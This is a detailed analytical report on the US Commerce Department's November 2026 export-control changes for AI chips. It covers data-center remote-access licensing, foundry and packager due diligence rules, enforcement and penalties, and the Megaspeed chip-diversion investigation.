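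BIS expected the January policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year, and its standard estimate is that an application takes 29.7 minutes to complete. ArentFox Schiff implied that applying would be harder than that. It expected exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply" to get licenses as long as relations between the US and China stayed calm, but doubted whether the Chinese government would let companies buy the chips.

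### Services that began before publication

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, but some news reports suggested that companies had three months before anything changed. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), for instance, said "the rule takes effect in 90 days". A supplier that relied on the article and shipped 1,000 H200s in December to a data center with a large Chinese customer would have lacked the required license.

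The 90-day period in § 744.24(b)(3) ends on February 17, 2027 and applies only to data centers that were already providing significant compute to restricted companies before publication. It does not cover an operator that signed a contract in October but switched on the service in December. An operator that rented 500 H200s to a Chinese company in October was below the threshold, so it needs a license before it increases the number to 800. An operator that was already renting out 800 is covered for those, but probably not for 400 more that it adds in January.

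The 90 days do not cover deliveries either. A supplier that knows of such a service needs a license for new covered items even before the data center's own deadline passes. That appears to include a single replacement for a broken H200, unless a license exception applies.

BIS requires data centers to "obtain" a license by the deadline, not just apply for one. The government has up to 90 days to decide an application, so it could take until February 17 to decide one that BIS registered on November 19, and until March 5 for one registered on December 5. Public comments close on January 19, which leaves BIS 29 days to respond to complaints about the deadline before it passes. An operator still waiting in February can avoid the problem by renting fewer chips to restricted companies. If it rents them 800 H200s, taking back 43 would bring the total within the threshold.

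BIS warns that operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is different from declaring the continued service a violation, for which BIS could seek a fine. It probably means that the operator would have trouble getting more American chips, for example because BIS lists it by name. That could be worse than a fine for a data center that plans to replace its hardware every few years, but it is a much weaker threat to an operator that intends to run its present chips until they wear out.

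It is also unclear how the deadline applies to recommender systems. BIS states their exemption directly after the deadline in its summary, which suggests that an operator serving only a Chinese shop's recommender does not need to apply for a license. But Morrison Foerster treats how the two provisions interact as a question that needs separate discussion.

### Goods already on their way

BIS included a separate 30-day clause for shipments in transit. Morrison Foerster describes the clause as conditional. Counted from publication, it expires on December 19, 2026. BIS has put similar clauses in many earlier rules. They usually let goods proceed under the previous requirements if, on the effective date, the goods were already aboard a carrier, on the dock for loading or on their way to the port under an actual order. The goods usually also have to complete the trip before the clause expires.

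On those usual terms, a server that left Taiwan by ship on November 17 could continue to Malaysia without a new license, but one still in the factory's warehouse on November 19 would need a license, even if the buyer had paid for it in September. Exporters should check the exact conditions in the rule, because a shipment that fails any of them needs a license.

The clause covers only the shipment. If the server arrives on December 10 and the operator then uses it to start a large service for a Chinese company, the operator seems to need a license for that service, because the service began after publication.

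### Does BIS have the authority?

Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that gave restricted companies remote access. The dispute arises from the Export Control Reform Act, which lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Renting out a computer is a service, and the customer receives no item.

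BIS said the same in its 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions. Latham & Watkins notes that BIS's 2016 regulation on cloud storage again dealt with sending and storing technology and source code. Congress gave BIS some power over services but limited it to certain activities of US persons, and a Malaysian operator is not a US person. A challenger could argue that Congress would have written a broader provision if it had wanted BIS to license cloud computing everywhere. The challenger could also cite BIS's press release, which describes the rule as one to "address remote access", as evidence that the real target is the service.

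The argument for BIS starts from the fact that chips are items. For decades BIS has required licenses for ordinary goods when the exporter knows they will go into a missile or a nuclear program, without anyone thinking that this regulates missile-building. Serving a restricted company is likewise a use of the chips. For chips already abroad, a change in end use counts as an in-country transfer. On this view, BIS has not contradicted its old opinions, because providing computing power is still not an export. Sending chips abroad for that purpose is an export, and redirecting chips already there to that purpose is a transfer.

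How well this works depends on the timing. BIS has clear authority over new shipments, because a chip that crosses a border is an export or reexport under any definition. The only new element in that case is the prohibited use.

BIS's case is more open to dispute when an operator gives installed chips to a new customer. The operator can argue that nothing relevant has changed, because it is still the end user and the chips still do calculations for paying customers in the same building. If every new customer were a change of end use, cloud companies would make thousands of in-country transfers a day. BIS can reply that it has defined providing significant compute to a restricted company as a particular use, and that switching to it from any other use is a change. That reply is reasonable, but it holds only if BIS can define a use by who benefits from it.

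The requirement is hardest for BIS to apply to services that were already running. If an operator began renting 800 H200s to a Chinese company in March 2026 and continues, no chip crosses a border after November 19 and the chips' use doesn't change. BIS would have to argue either that continuing is a transfer or that the operator already needed a license in March. The first argument stretches the word "change" in the definition of a transfer. The second conflicts with BIS's own opinions, unless an older control applied, such as those on weapons and military intelligence that BIS cited in its May 2025 policy statement. Courts are also reluctant to let an agency change the legal consequences of past conduct. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency can make retroactive rules only if Congress has expressly given it that power.

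BIS may have chosen the phrase "future export restrictions" with this weakness in mind. BIS can restrict later shipments to a data center without proving that the data center broke any rule.

BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026 does not settle the matter. Hogan Lovells describes it as addressing data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. Using lawfully received chips to serve a Chinese customer is a different problem. The guidance also temporarily permits operators to keep using installed chips, but only if their activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) point out.

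The dispute makes applying for a license risky for an operator, because it has to give BIS details of a service that BIS may regard as having been unlawful from the start. But an operator that doesn't apply could lose future supplies. An operator would be wise to have a lawyer review its original deliveries before it files.

A court may not resolve the question soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal rules. A company could still argue that BIS had acted wholly outside its powers, but in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court confined such claims to extreme cases. A company could also raise the point as a defense if BIS tried to punish it, but few operators that depend on American chips will want to try either.

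### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could end most of the dispute by giving BIS power over remote access directly. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Latham & Watkins quotes the bill as defining remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

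BIS could use this power to require a license to continue a service that had been running for years. The power could also cover far more than AI chips, because the definition includes any item subject to the EAR. An earlier version, which the House passed in September 2024, also named quantum computers.

The bill would not prohibit any rental until BIS wrote regulations saying which items, customers and uses need a license. BIS would also have to clarify the definition, which covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence is a much lower standard than the knowledge that § 744.24 requires. But the phrase describes the foreign person's access, so it is unclear whether a provider would be liable for carelessly failing to notice who its customer was.

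Both sides of the legal dispute can use the bill. Dave McCormick, the Republican senator who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on chips remotely. The House sponsor, Mike Lawler, told Congress that physical export controls do not apply to remote access, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. If the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked the power, a challenger will ask how BIS gained it ten months after the House vote. Moolenaar, by contrast, said that the bill "makes it clear" that cloud computing falls under export control law, which could mean that it already did. Statements about an unpassed bill usually carry little weight in court. McCormick's and Lawler's are also less damaging to BIS than they seem, because both men were talking about access itself, and BIS has tied its requirement to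 the chips.

The bill has broad support, but little time is left to pass it. The first version stalled in the Senate. Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0, and the House passed it 369–22 in January 2026. McCormick and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced the Senate version in December 2025. In March 2026 that version was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, and Latham & Watkins gave the legislation "a fair chance" of eventually becoming law. In mid-November, the Associated Press still reported only that the House had passed the bill. The bill lapses if the Senate has not acted by the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027, about six weeks before the deadline for services already running. Its supporters would then have to start again.

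## Rules for chip designers, foundries and packagers

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent Nvidia's chips can design its own, but it needs a foundry to make them. TSMC and Samsung, the leading foundries for advanced chips, use American tools, so their chips are generally subject to the EAR. Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries and packagers to presume that almost any modern processor is an AI chip for data centers, unless they have one of three kinds of evidence that it is not. In November 2026, BIS stopped accepting two of these kinds of evidence for designers in China, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and many other countries.

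### How a barred company can get chips made

A foundry knows a chip's manufacturing process and size, but it may not know how fast the finished product will calculate. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in January 2025 that contracts can forbid a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge even from the file. The foundry may also never see the finished chip, because the die, a bare piece of silicon, leaves the factory before it is packaged. A packaging company then mounts one or more dies in a protective case, sometimes with memory beside them, and can combine two modest dies into one powerful processor.

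In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die from TSMC, which was not allowed to make such chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025, BIS added 16 companies to the Entity List, including Sophgo and two in Singapore.

Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, whatever the customer said about its speed. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits of 3A090. Nvidia's L4, for example, has about 35.8 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory, but it belongs in 3A090.a. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packager build it into a larger product.

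### What foundries and packagers must presume

BIS replaced this warning sign with a stricter system, usually called the foundry due diligence rule, which companies had to follow from January 31, 2025. It covers "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits". Logic chips perform calculations, unlike memory chips, which store data. The rule applies to a logic chip if the foundry makes it with a 16/14-nanometer or newer process, or if it has non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Recent phone and laptop processors meet this definition, as do many chips for cars and network switches.

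When a foundry or packager exports, reexports or transfers such a chip, it must presume both that the chip is in 3A090.a and that its designer made or marketed it for data centers. According to ArentFox Schiff, most phone processors stay outside 3A090.a because they are not for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800, but a foundry that cannot overcome the presumption must treat even a phone processor as an AI chip for a data center.

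The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers. Once the designer has received its chips, it classifies them by their real performance and can sell them on that basis. The presumption also does not apply to finished computers in 4A090 or servers in certain .z categories. It mainly affects shipments of dies from a foundry to a packager, and shipments of chips from either of them to the designer.

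### Approved and authorized designers

The easiest way to overcome the presumption depends on the designer's status with BIS. An approved designer is a company that BIS has put on a public list after a review by several US agencies. The first list had 33 companies, mostly large American ones such as Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, but also MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, Infineon of Germany and Sony of Japan.

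A company that wants to join the list must describe its owners, its subsidiaries, its ties to governments or armed forces, and the chips it expects to design. It must also agree to inspections by US officials. The reviewing agencies consider the company's record on export controls and how well its home country controls exports. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau cannot join. BIS says a rejected application creates no new license requirement and does not prevent the company from getting licenses.

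Authorized designers do not need to go through this review first. A company qualifies if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5, which contain mainly US allies and partners, and if neither it nor its ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also give its foundry information for the foundry's quarterly reports to BIS, including the models and quantities of chips presumed to be in 3A090.a. The foundry fills in a questionnaire about each authorized designer, with questions such as whether a freight company is named as the final destination or whether someone seems to be overpaying. It must investigate any worrying answer before it goes ahead.

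Authorized status was meant to be temporary. BIS first required designers to apply for approved status if they wanted to remain authorized after April 13, 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to December 31, 2026. BIS expected the delay to lead to 75 more applications, which designers submit as requests for advisory opinions, and 20 more approved designers.

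The wording creates a problem for companies that applied early. After December 31, a designer's authorized status ends 180 days after it applied. A company that applies on December 31 would keep the status until June 29, 2027. On a literal reading, one that applied on June 1, 2026 and is still waiting would lose it on January 1, because its 180 days ran out in November. BIS writes in the summary of its April rule that applicants may count as authorized for 180 days after the deadline, which suggests it did not intend to penalize early applicants. A designer in this position should get BIS to confirm its status before the end of December.

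### Three ways to overcome the presumption

Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry or packager needed one of the following:

- **Designer's data sheet:** An approved or authorized designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, and the figures put it outside 3A090.a. There is no limit on the number of transistors.
- **Foundry's count:** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
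- **Packager's count:** A packager on BIS's approved list does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

The transistor limit is 30 billion for any chip. It rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later, but only for packages without high-bandwidth memory, which most leading AI processors need. BIS did not mention 2028. It probably meant the 35 billion limit to apply that year too, but on a literal reading the limit drops back to 30 billion.

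To estimate a die's transistor count, the company multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimeter. If the process fits 125 million and the die measures 200 square millimeters, the estimate is 25 billion. The true number is often lower, because designers seldom fill the whole die that densely. If the estimate is too high, the foundry or packager can count the transistors in the design file with standard software. It must add up the counts for all the advanced logic dies in a package, so two dies of 25 billion each total 50 billion and fail the test.

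BIS chose the transistor count because foundries and packagers can check it, but it is only a rough guide to performance. A 200-square-millimeter die that performs 200 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 1,600 and a performance density of 8, so 3A090.a covers it. Yet it could have 25 billion transistors, few enough to pass the count. More such chips could pass under the higher limits. In 2029, a chip with as many transistors as the L4 could pass, although the L4 exceeds the current performance limits.

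### What BIS changed in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it has reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption for chip designers in destinations that "face a license requirement" for advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the change applies to designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

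The most specific account is *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), in Korea's *Electronic Times*. It reports that BIS no longer accepts the foundry's or the packager's count if the designer is located in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. The same applies to designers in the five newly listed countries. In these cases, BIS accepts only the data sheet of an approved or authorized designer.

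None of the five countries is in Group A:1 or A:5, so a designer with its headquarters in Singapore or Brazil cannot be an authorized designer and has to become an approved one. Chinese designers cannot be either, so the change requires a license for every advanced logic chip that a foundry ships for them, including chips for phones and cars.

| Designer | Evidence BIS accepted before November 19, 2026 | Evidence BIS accepts now | Status the designer could still obtain |
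|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as Nvidia | Data sheet or either count | Same | Already approved |
| Authorized, in Japan | Data sheet or either count | Same, but the data sheet only while the status lasts | Approved |
| In the Philippines, no status | Either count | Same | Approved |
| In Singapore, no status | Either count | None | Approved |
| In the United Arab Emirates, no status | Either count | None | Approved |
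| In China, or elsewhere with a Chinese ultimate parent | Either count | None | None |

The treatment of designers in Israel, which has many chip startups, is unclear. The *Electronic Times* description would cover them because Israel is in D:4, but the restored license requirement for advanced chips does not apply there. If BIS's summary is more accurate, Israeli designers keep both counts. They would need the regulation or BIS to confirm this, because Israel is not in A:1 or A:5 and its companies cannot rely on authorized status instead.

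It is also somewhat unclear when a failed presumption leads to a license requirement. The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement used to settle the question, but it is gone. 이 (2026), in the *Segye Ilbo* newspaper article *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담*, describes a new worldwide requirement, under which a foundry or packager needs a license to export certain advanced chips to any country if their designer is neither approved nor authorized. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes does not include such a requirement. If there is none, a chip that fails the presumption needs a license only when its destination or recipient would require one for a real AI chip.

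### A Singapore designer before and after the change

Suppose a locally owned Singapore company designs a processor for security cameras. The chip has 25 billion transistors, about as many as Apple's M3 laptop processor, and no high-bandwidth memory. Its TPP is 400, far below every limit in 3A090. TSMC makes the dies in Taiwan, and ASE, an approved packager, packages them there and sends the finished chips to Singapore. The designer is not on the approved list.

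Before November 19, 2026, the parties could proceed as follows:

1. TSMC makes the dies with a 5-nanometer process, so both it and ASE have to presume that the chip is in 3A090.a and meant for data centers.
2. The designer's own data sheet cannot overcome the presumption, because the designer is neither approved nor authorized.
3. ASE estimates the transistor count at 25 billion, below the limit of 30 billion, and attests to it.
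4. The attestation overcomes the presumption for both companies. The chip is not an AI chip by its real performance either, so ASE can ship it to Singapore without a license under the chip controls.

After the change, ASE can still count the transistors, but BIS no longer accepts the result because the designer is in Singapore. ASE has to treat the camera chip as 3A090.a and needs a license to ship it there. The same applies if Samsung makes the chip in Korea and packages it itself, because BIS no longer accepts the foundry's count for this designer either.

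License exception ACM covers chips that are still being manufactured, but in January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security limited it to cover 3A090.a chips only if an approved or authorized company designed them.

It is unclear whether TSMC also needs a license to send the dies to a packager in Korea. It does if the requirement is worldwide, as *Segye Ilbo* describes it, but not if the ordinary destination rules apply, because Korea is not on any of the lists. The same uncertainty applies if the packager ships finished chips straight to a camera maker in Germany.

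The designer can now either have its suppliers apply for licenses or apply to become an approved designer, after which its data sheet would be enough. It cannot practically switch to an older manufacturing process that the presumption does not cover, because a chip with 25 billion transistors would become too large to make in one piece. Once the designer has the chips in Singapore, it can sell them to the German camera maker without regard to the presumption, since it is neither a foundry nor a packager.

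If the same designer had its headquarters in Tokyo and a Singaporean parent, the parent's location could still rule out both counts. But the designer could be authorized for the time being, because authorized status excludes only companies with parents in D:5 countries or Macau. If its ultimate parent were in Shenzhen, it could not obtain either status, and its suppliers would need a license no matter how slow the chip was.

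### Effects on TSMC, Samsung and the packagers

On November 19, the *Financial Times* reported that Samsung and TSMC had told Chinese customers they would hold back some chips pending US licenses. It named ByteDance and Kunlun, the AI chip business of the Chinese search company Baidu, as Samsung customers. The pause did not cover everything Samsung makes for them, and nobody has confirmed how many chips it affects. Reuters reported that TSMC had ordered a halt to affected Chinese orders for chips made with processes of 16 nanometers and below. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) summarizes both reports.

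These Chinese companies could previously get chips without a license if an independent packager confirmed that the product was outside the controls. That helped makers of phone chips too. One industry source told the *Financial Times* that the United States would probably license consumer phone chips, but that waiting for the licenses could seriously disrupt production. An advanced chip usually spends months in the factory, so foundries had dies in production when the rule took effect. The 30-day clause for goods in transit does not cover these dies, at least on its usual terms.

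The damage to Samsung's foundry business depends on how quickly BIS issues licenses and how much of Samsung's advanced output goes to designers without approved status. Samsung is a much smaller foundry than TSMC and has struggled to win large customers for its newest processes, so losing a few Chinese AI chip orders could hurt it more than TSMC. However, Tesla, a large customer with approved status, signed a contract with Samsung worth about $16.5 billion in 2025.

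Korean packagers have a less direct problem. According to 이 of the *Electronic Times*, six of the 24 packagers on BIS's approved list are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Their approval let them offer small chip designers a transistor count that BIS would accept. They can still offer this to a designer in the Philippines, but not to one in Singapore or China, so designers in those two countries have less reason to choose an approved packager over a cheaper one. A foundry may still require an approved packager, however.

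*美祭黃仁勳條款管制出口 7台廠影響一次看*, from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, reports that analysts in Taiwan expected some short-term uncertainty as companies check their supply chains, but a limited effect on the Taiwanese chip industry. They thought that large companies such as TSMC and ASE would benefit from being good at compliance. A limited effect is plausible for TSMC, which earned only about 11 percent of its revenue from customers in China in 2024, some of it from older processes that the presumption does not cover. It is less certain for smaller packagers and designers, which have fewer customers and fewer lawyers.

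### The case for the change and its cost

A transistor count shows roughly how large a chip is, but not who ordered it. The *Electronic Times* describes the practice that BIS wants to stop: a Chinese-funded company sets up a front in Southeast Asia, divides an AI processor into dies below the transistor limit, and has a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. The count for each die could be accurate, because the company evades the rule afterwards, when it combines the chips or sends them to China. Approval requires the designer to disclose its ownership to the US government, which is better placed than a foundry to discover a hidden Chinese owner.

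BIS had also observed "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through middlemen and shell companies. BIS says designers in Taiwan and Groups A:1 and A:5 account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most of the foundries' business can continue under the authorized designers' arrangement for now.

However, the change is a blunt way to find hidden owners. It treats a camera chip from a Singapore family business the same as a disguised AI chip from Shenzhen until BIS has reviewed the designer or the transaction. A Chinese front company that moves to the Philippines can still use either count, unless BIS finds out who owns it or the Secretary of Commerce adds the Philippines to the list. BIS could have kept the counts for designers in the five countries and also required a verified ownership chart. That would have burdened honest designers less, but foundries would again have had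 to judge documents from a customer that might be lying.

Honest designers also depend on the foundry or packager to apply for a license. Either would readily do this for a large phone company, but may decide that a startup that orders a few hundred wafers a year isn't worth the effort. The startup can avoid repeated applications by becoming an approved designer, but several US agencies have to review it first, and it doesn't have authorized status while it waits.

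In January 2025, BIS estimated that the foundry due diligence rule would produce 375 more license applications a year. The number is now likely to be higher, because BIS made that estimate before it closed either way of avoiding a license. For a small designer, the delay matters more than the paperwork. If a customer needs the camera chip in March and the license arrives in May, the designer may lose the sale to a competitor in Taiwan or Japan whose chip is at least as fast but no safer.

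The burden falls on countries that have been trying to move from packaging chips to designing them. In March 2025, Malaysia agreed to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training, so that Malaysian companies could develop their own products. A startup that uses those designs to make an advanced processor will need approved status, or a license for its foundry or packager, before it can receive its first chips in Malaysia.

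## How violations are found and punished

BIS can often trace where advanced chips went, because sellers, shippers and customs offices keep records of them. It knows much less about who uses the chips afterwards. If an operator in Johor switches 800 installed H200s from a Japanese customer to a Chinese one, no goods cross a border, and perhaps only the operator and the new customer know about the change. BIS has to enforce § 744.24 with methods it developed mainly to catch goods that go to the wrong place.

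### What BIS can see

An exporter in the United States files an electronic declaration that names the recipient, the ECCN and the value, but a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia produces no such declaration. For those shipments, BIS depends on the companies' own records, which the EAR requires them to keep for five years. A chipmaker's records may not identify the data center that receives its chips. Nvidia, for example, sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, which then sell to operators.

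The November rule gives BIS more information about shipments to the five newly listed countries, through license applications and the reports on chips for American companies. But for a shipment from Taiwan to Germany or Japan, the data center's customer may be the only reason a license is required, and if nobody applies, BIS may never learn about that customer.

Most evidence of use is in contracts, invoices and access logs, all of which the operator holds. BIS can learn of a hidden customer from an employee, a competitor or a bank that reports a suspicious payment. Companies also report their own violations, because BIS reduces penalties for those that do. BIS can subpoena records from companies in the United States, but it has little power to compel a Malaysian operator with no American business.

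BIS also inspects sites abroad, before it grants a license or after delivery, with the host government's consent. An inspector can compare serial numbers with sales records to confirm that the servers are where they should be on that day. This is good evidence against smuggling, but it doesn't show who uses the chips. A company in Hangzhou could be using all 1,000 H200s in the right building in Johor. To check compliance with § 744.24, the inspector also needs the customer contracts and access records. If a company or its government prevents a check, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which bars it from receiving goods under license exceptions.

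BIS has few people for this work. It had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reported in 2025 that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS completed about 1,500 checks abroad in fiscal year 2023. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, up from $191 million the year before. That money pays for licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for every kind of controlled product.

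Chipmakers and host governments can take some steps that BIS cannot. Nvidia can refuse to supply a customer without having to prove a violation, but that doesn't recover chips it has already sold. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips, which gives its authorities a record of chips that leave the country openly. Neither measure shows who is renting the chips that remain in data centers.

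### Penalties

The Export Control Reform Act allows criminal and civil penalties. The table shows the civil maximum that BIS set in January 2025, which the government did not adjust for inflation in 2026.

| Measure | What the government has to show | Maximum penalty or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | A willful violation, beyond a reasonable doubt | $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison |
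| Civil penalty | A violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, per violation |
| Denial order | A violation | Loss of the right to take part in transactions subject to the EAR |
| Temporary denial order | That an order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation | The same loss for up to 180 days, renewable |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe that a foreign party acts against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so | License requirement for some or all items |

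If a supplier sells 1,000 H200s for $30 million without the required license, the civil penalty can reach $60 million. The maximum is less certain for an operator that redirects chips it already has, because there is no sale. BIS could argue for basing it on the value of the chips or on the rent.

BIS can usually impose a civil penalty without proving intent, but under section 744.24 it has to prove knowledge, which makes that section harder to enforce.

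The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. These are charges, not convictions. They concern smuggling, and prosecutors have not yet had time to test in court the new control on chip use.

The statement also describes an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration, without giving the amounts. In 2023, under Biden, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million. Eighteen times that penalty is $5.4 billion, so either recent penalties exceed that sum or the departments compared something other than total penalties. The claim is weak evidence that a given violator is more likely to be caught.

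### Measures against foreign companies and countries

American prosecutors cannot easily reach an operator that has no staff or property in the United States, because they need an arrest abroad and an extradition. The Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict the operator's future supplies much faster. It threatens foreign persons involved in evasion with Entity List designations and "temporary export prohibitions", which probably means temporary denial orders.

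BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with three measures:

- **Import restrictions:** The Export Control Reform Act does not cover imports. The likeliest legal basis is section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, under which the President can restrict imports that threaten national security after an investigation by the Commerce Department.
- **New license requirements for advanced chips:** The Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the five already listed. BIS could also tighten the treatment of countries on the list, for example by ending the exclusion for American companies.
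- **A lower status in the export control system:** BIS could move a country to a less favorable Country Group. Singapore is in Group A:6, which makes it eligible for a license exception for some sensitive goods, and it could lose that.

BIS does not define "tolerate" in its summary of the rule. This leaves it unclear whether the word covers a government that lets its companies rent chips to Chinese customers because its own law permits it, or one that investigates smuggling and fails to prove it. The definition matters for Singapore, which does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but prosecutes companies that evade them through fraud, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offenses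 including fraud over server purchases. The offenses carry prison terms of up to 20 years.

### Megaspeed's business and the suspicions about it

Investigators began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, before the rule existed, and they have used almost all of these methods.

Megaspeed separated from 7Road, a Chinese video game company, in 2023 and quickly became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. In October 2025, the *New York Times* put its purchases at $2 billion. Two months later, Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of imported hardware. Johnson, in CyberScoop, cites reports that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. These figures cover different periods and don't all measure the same thing, and none shows how many chips went to China.

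There are three separate legal questions about this business:

1. **Did Megaspeed rent chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies?** It did, as the Associated Press has reported, and such renting was generally lawful before November 19, 2026.
2. **Did servers go on from Malaysia to China?** This would have been illegal without a license. Investigators suspect it, but neither government has announced proof. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports.
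3. **Was Megaspeed itself a restricted company?** If it had an ultimate parent headquartered in China, it needed licenses for advanced chips from November 2023 on, even for its own data centers in Malaysia. BIS gives "7Road International" as an alias of two Megaspeed companies, which is a reason to examine the ownership but does not establish a Chinese parent.

News coverage often mixes these questions with a fourth, whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites two sources who said she was probably someone who shared information rather than a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the published allegations of espionage, and China rejects them. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Even if she did work for Chinese intelligence, that would not show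 that any server reached China.

### Two investigations that shared little

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, after that request and at least a year after Megaspeed began buying, so the listing is poor evidence that chipmakers can find suspicious customers on their own.

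BIS visited Megaspeed in Singapore on June 24, 2025, and interviewed Alice Huang. The American departments call the visit an "enforcement action", while Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs calls it a voluntary check. The visit could settle only part of the matter, because the servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia. Neither government mentions a count of the servers in Malaysia in its statement.

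Singapore's police and customs had begun their own investigation in February 2025 into whether companies had made false declarations when buying servers. They learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the BIS visit, at least six months into the American investigation. The police interviewed Huang that day and impounded her passport.

To prove a false declaration, the police needed records from other countries showing where the servers went after Malaysia. They wanted information about Supermicro, an American server maker. The ministry writes that Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that Singapore asked the United States for help in July 2025 and several times from September on, with little result. The American departments' joint statement does not mention these requests.

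In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed offenses over the declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role in the company, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

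The US Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June 2025 visit. By late November 2026, neither department had announced charges against Megaspeed.

### The dispute over delay

On November 13, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list. He said Commerce "has the pen", according to *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026).

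Bessent's account raises the question of whether the End-User Review Committee voted on the listing earlier. Nobody has reported whether it did. The committee decides on additions to the Entity List by majority vote, and its members are the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. State, Defense and the Treasury could therefore have had a majority if all three wanted the listing, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the listings.

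Commerce answered Bessent with the joint statement of November 16, which presents the investigation as active and successful. The dates in the statement only partly support that description. Commerce acted before the scandal, but 17 months passed between the visit to Megaspeed and the listing. Prosecutors sometimes wait to avoid alerting a suspect, but this is a weak explanation here because BIS had already interviewed the chief executive. Trade diplomacy is another possible reason, which President Trump himself suggested. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, just before the trade truce with China.

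House Democrats suspect a third reason, interference by Nvidia. In a November 19 letter to Lutnick, they asked whether Commerce had let the company interfere with the investigation. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), another Reuters report, says Nvidia contacted the investigators directly in August 2025 and asked to meet one of them. A Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia had cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance, and BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". The contact does not prove interference, because investigators had asked Nvidia for records and could expect to hear from it.

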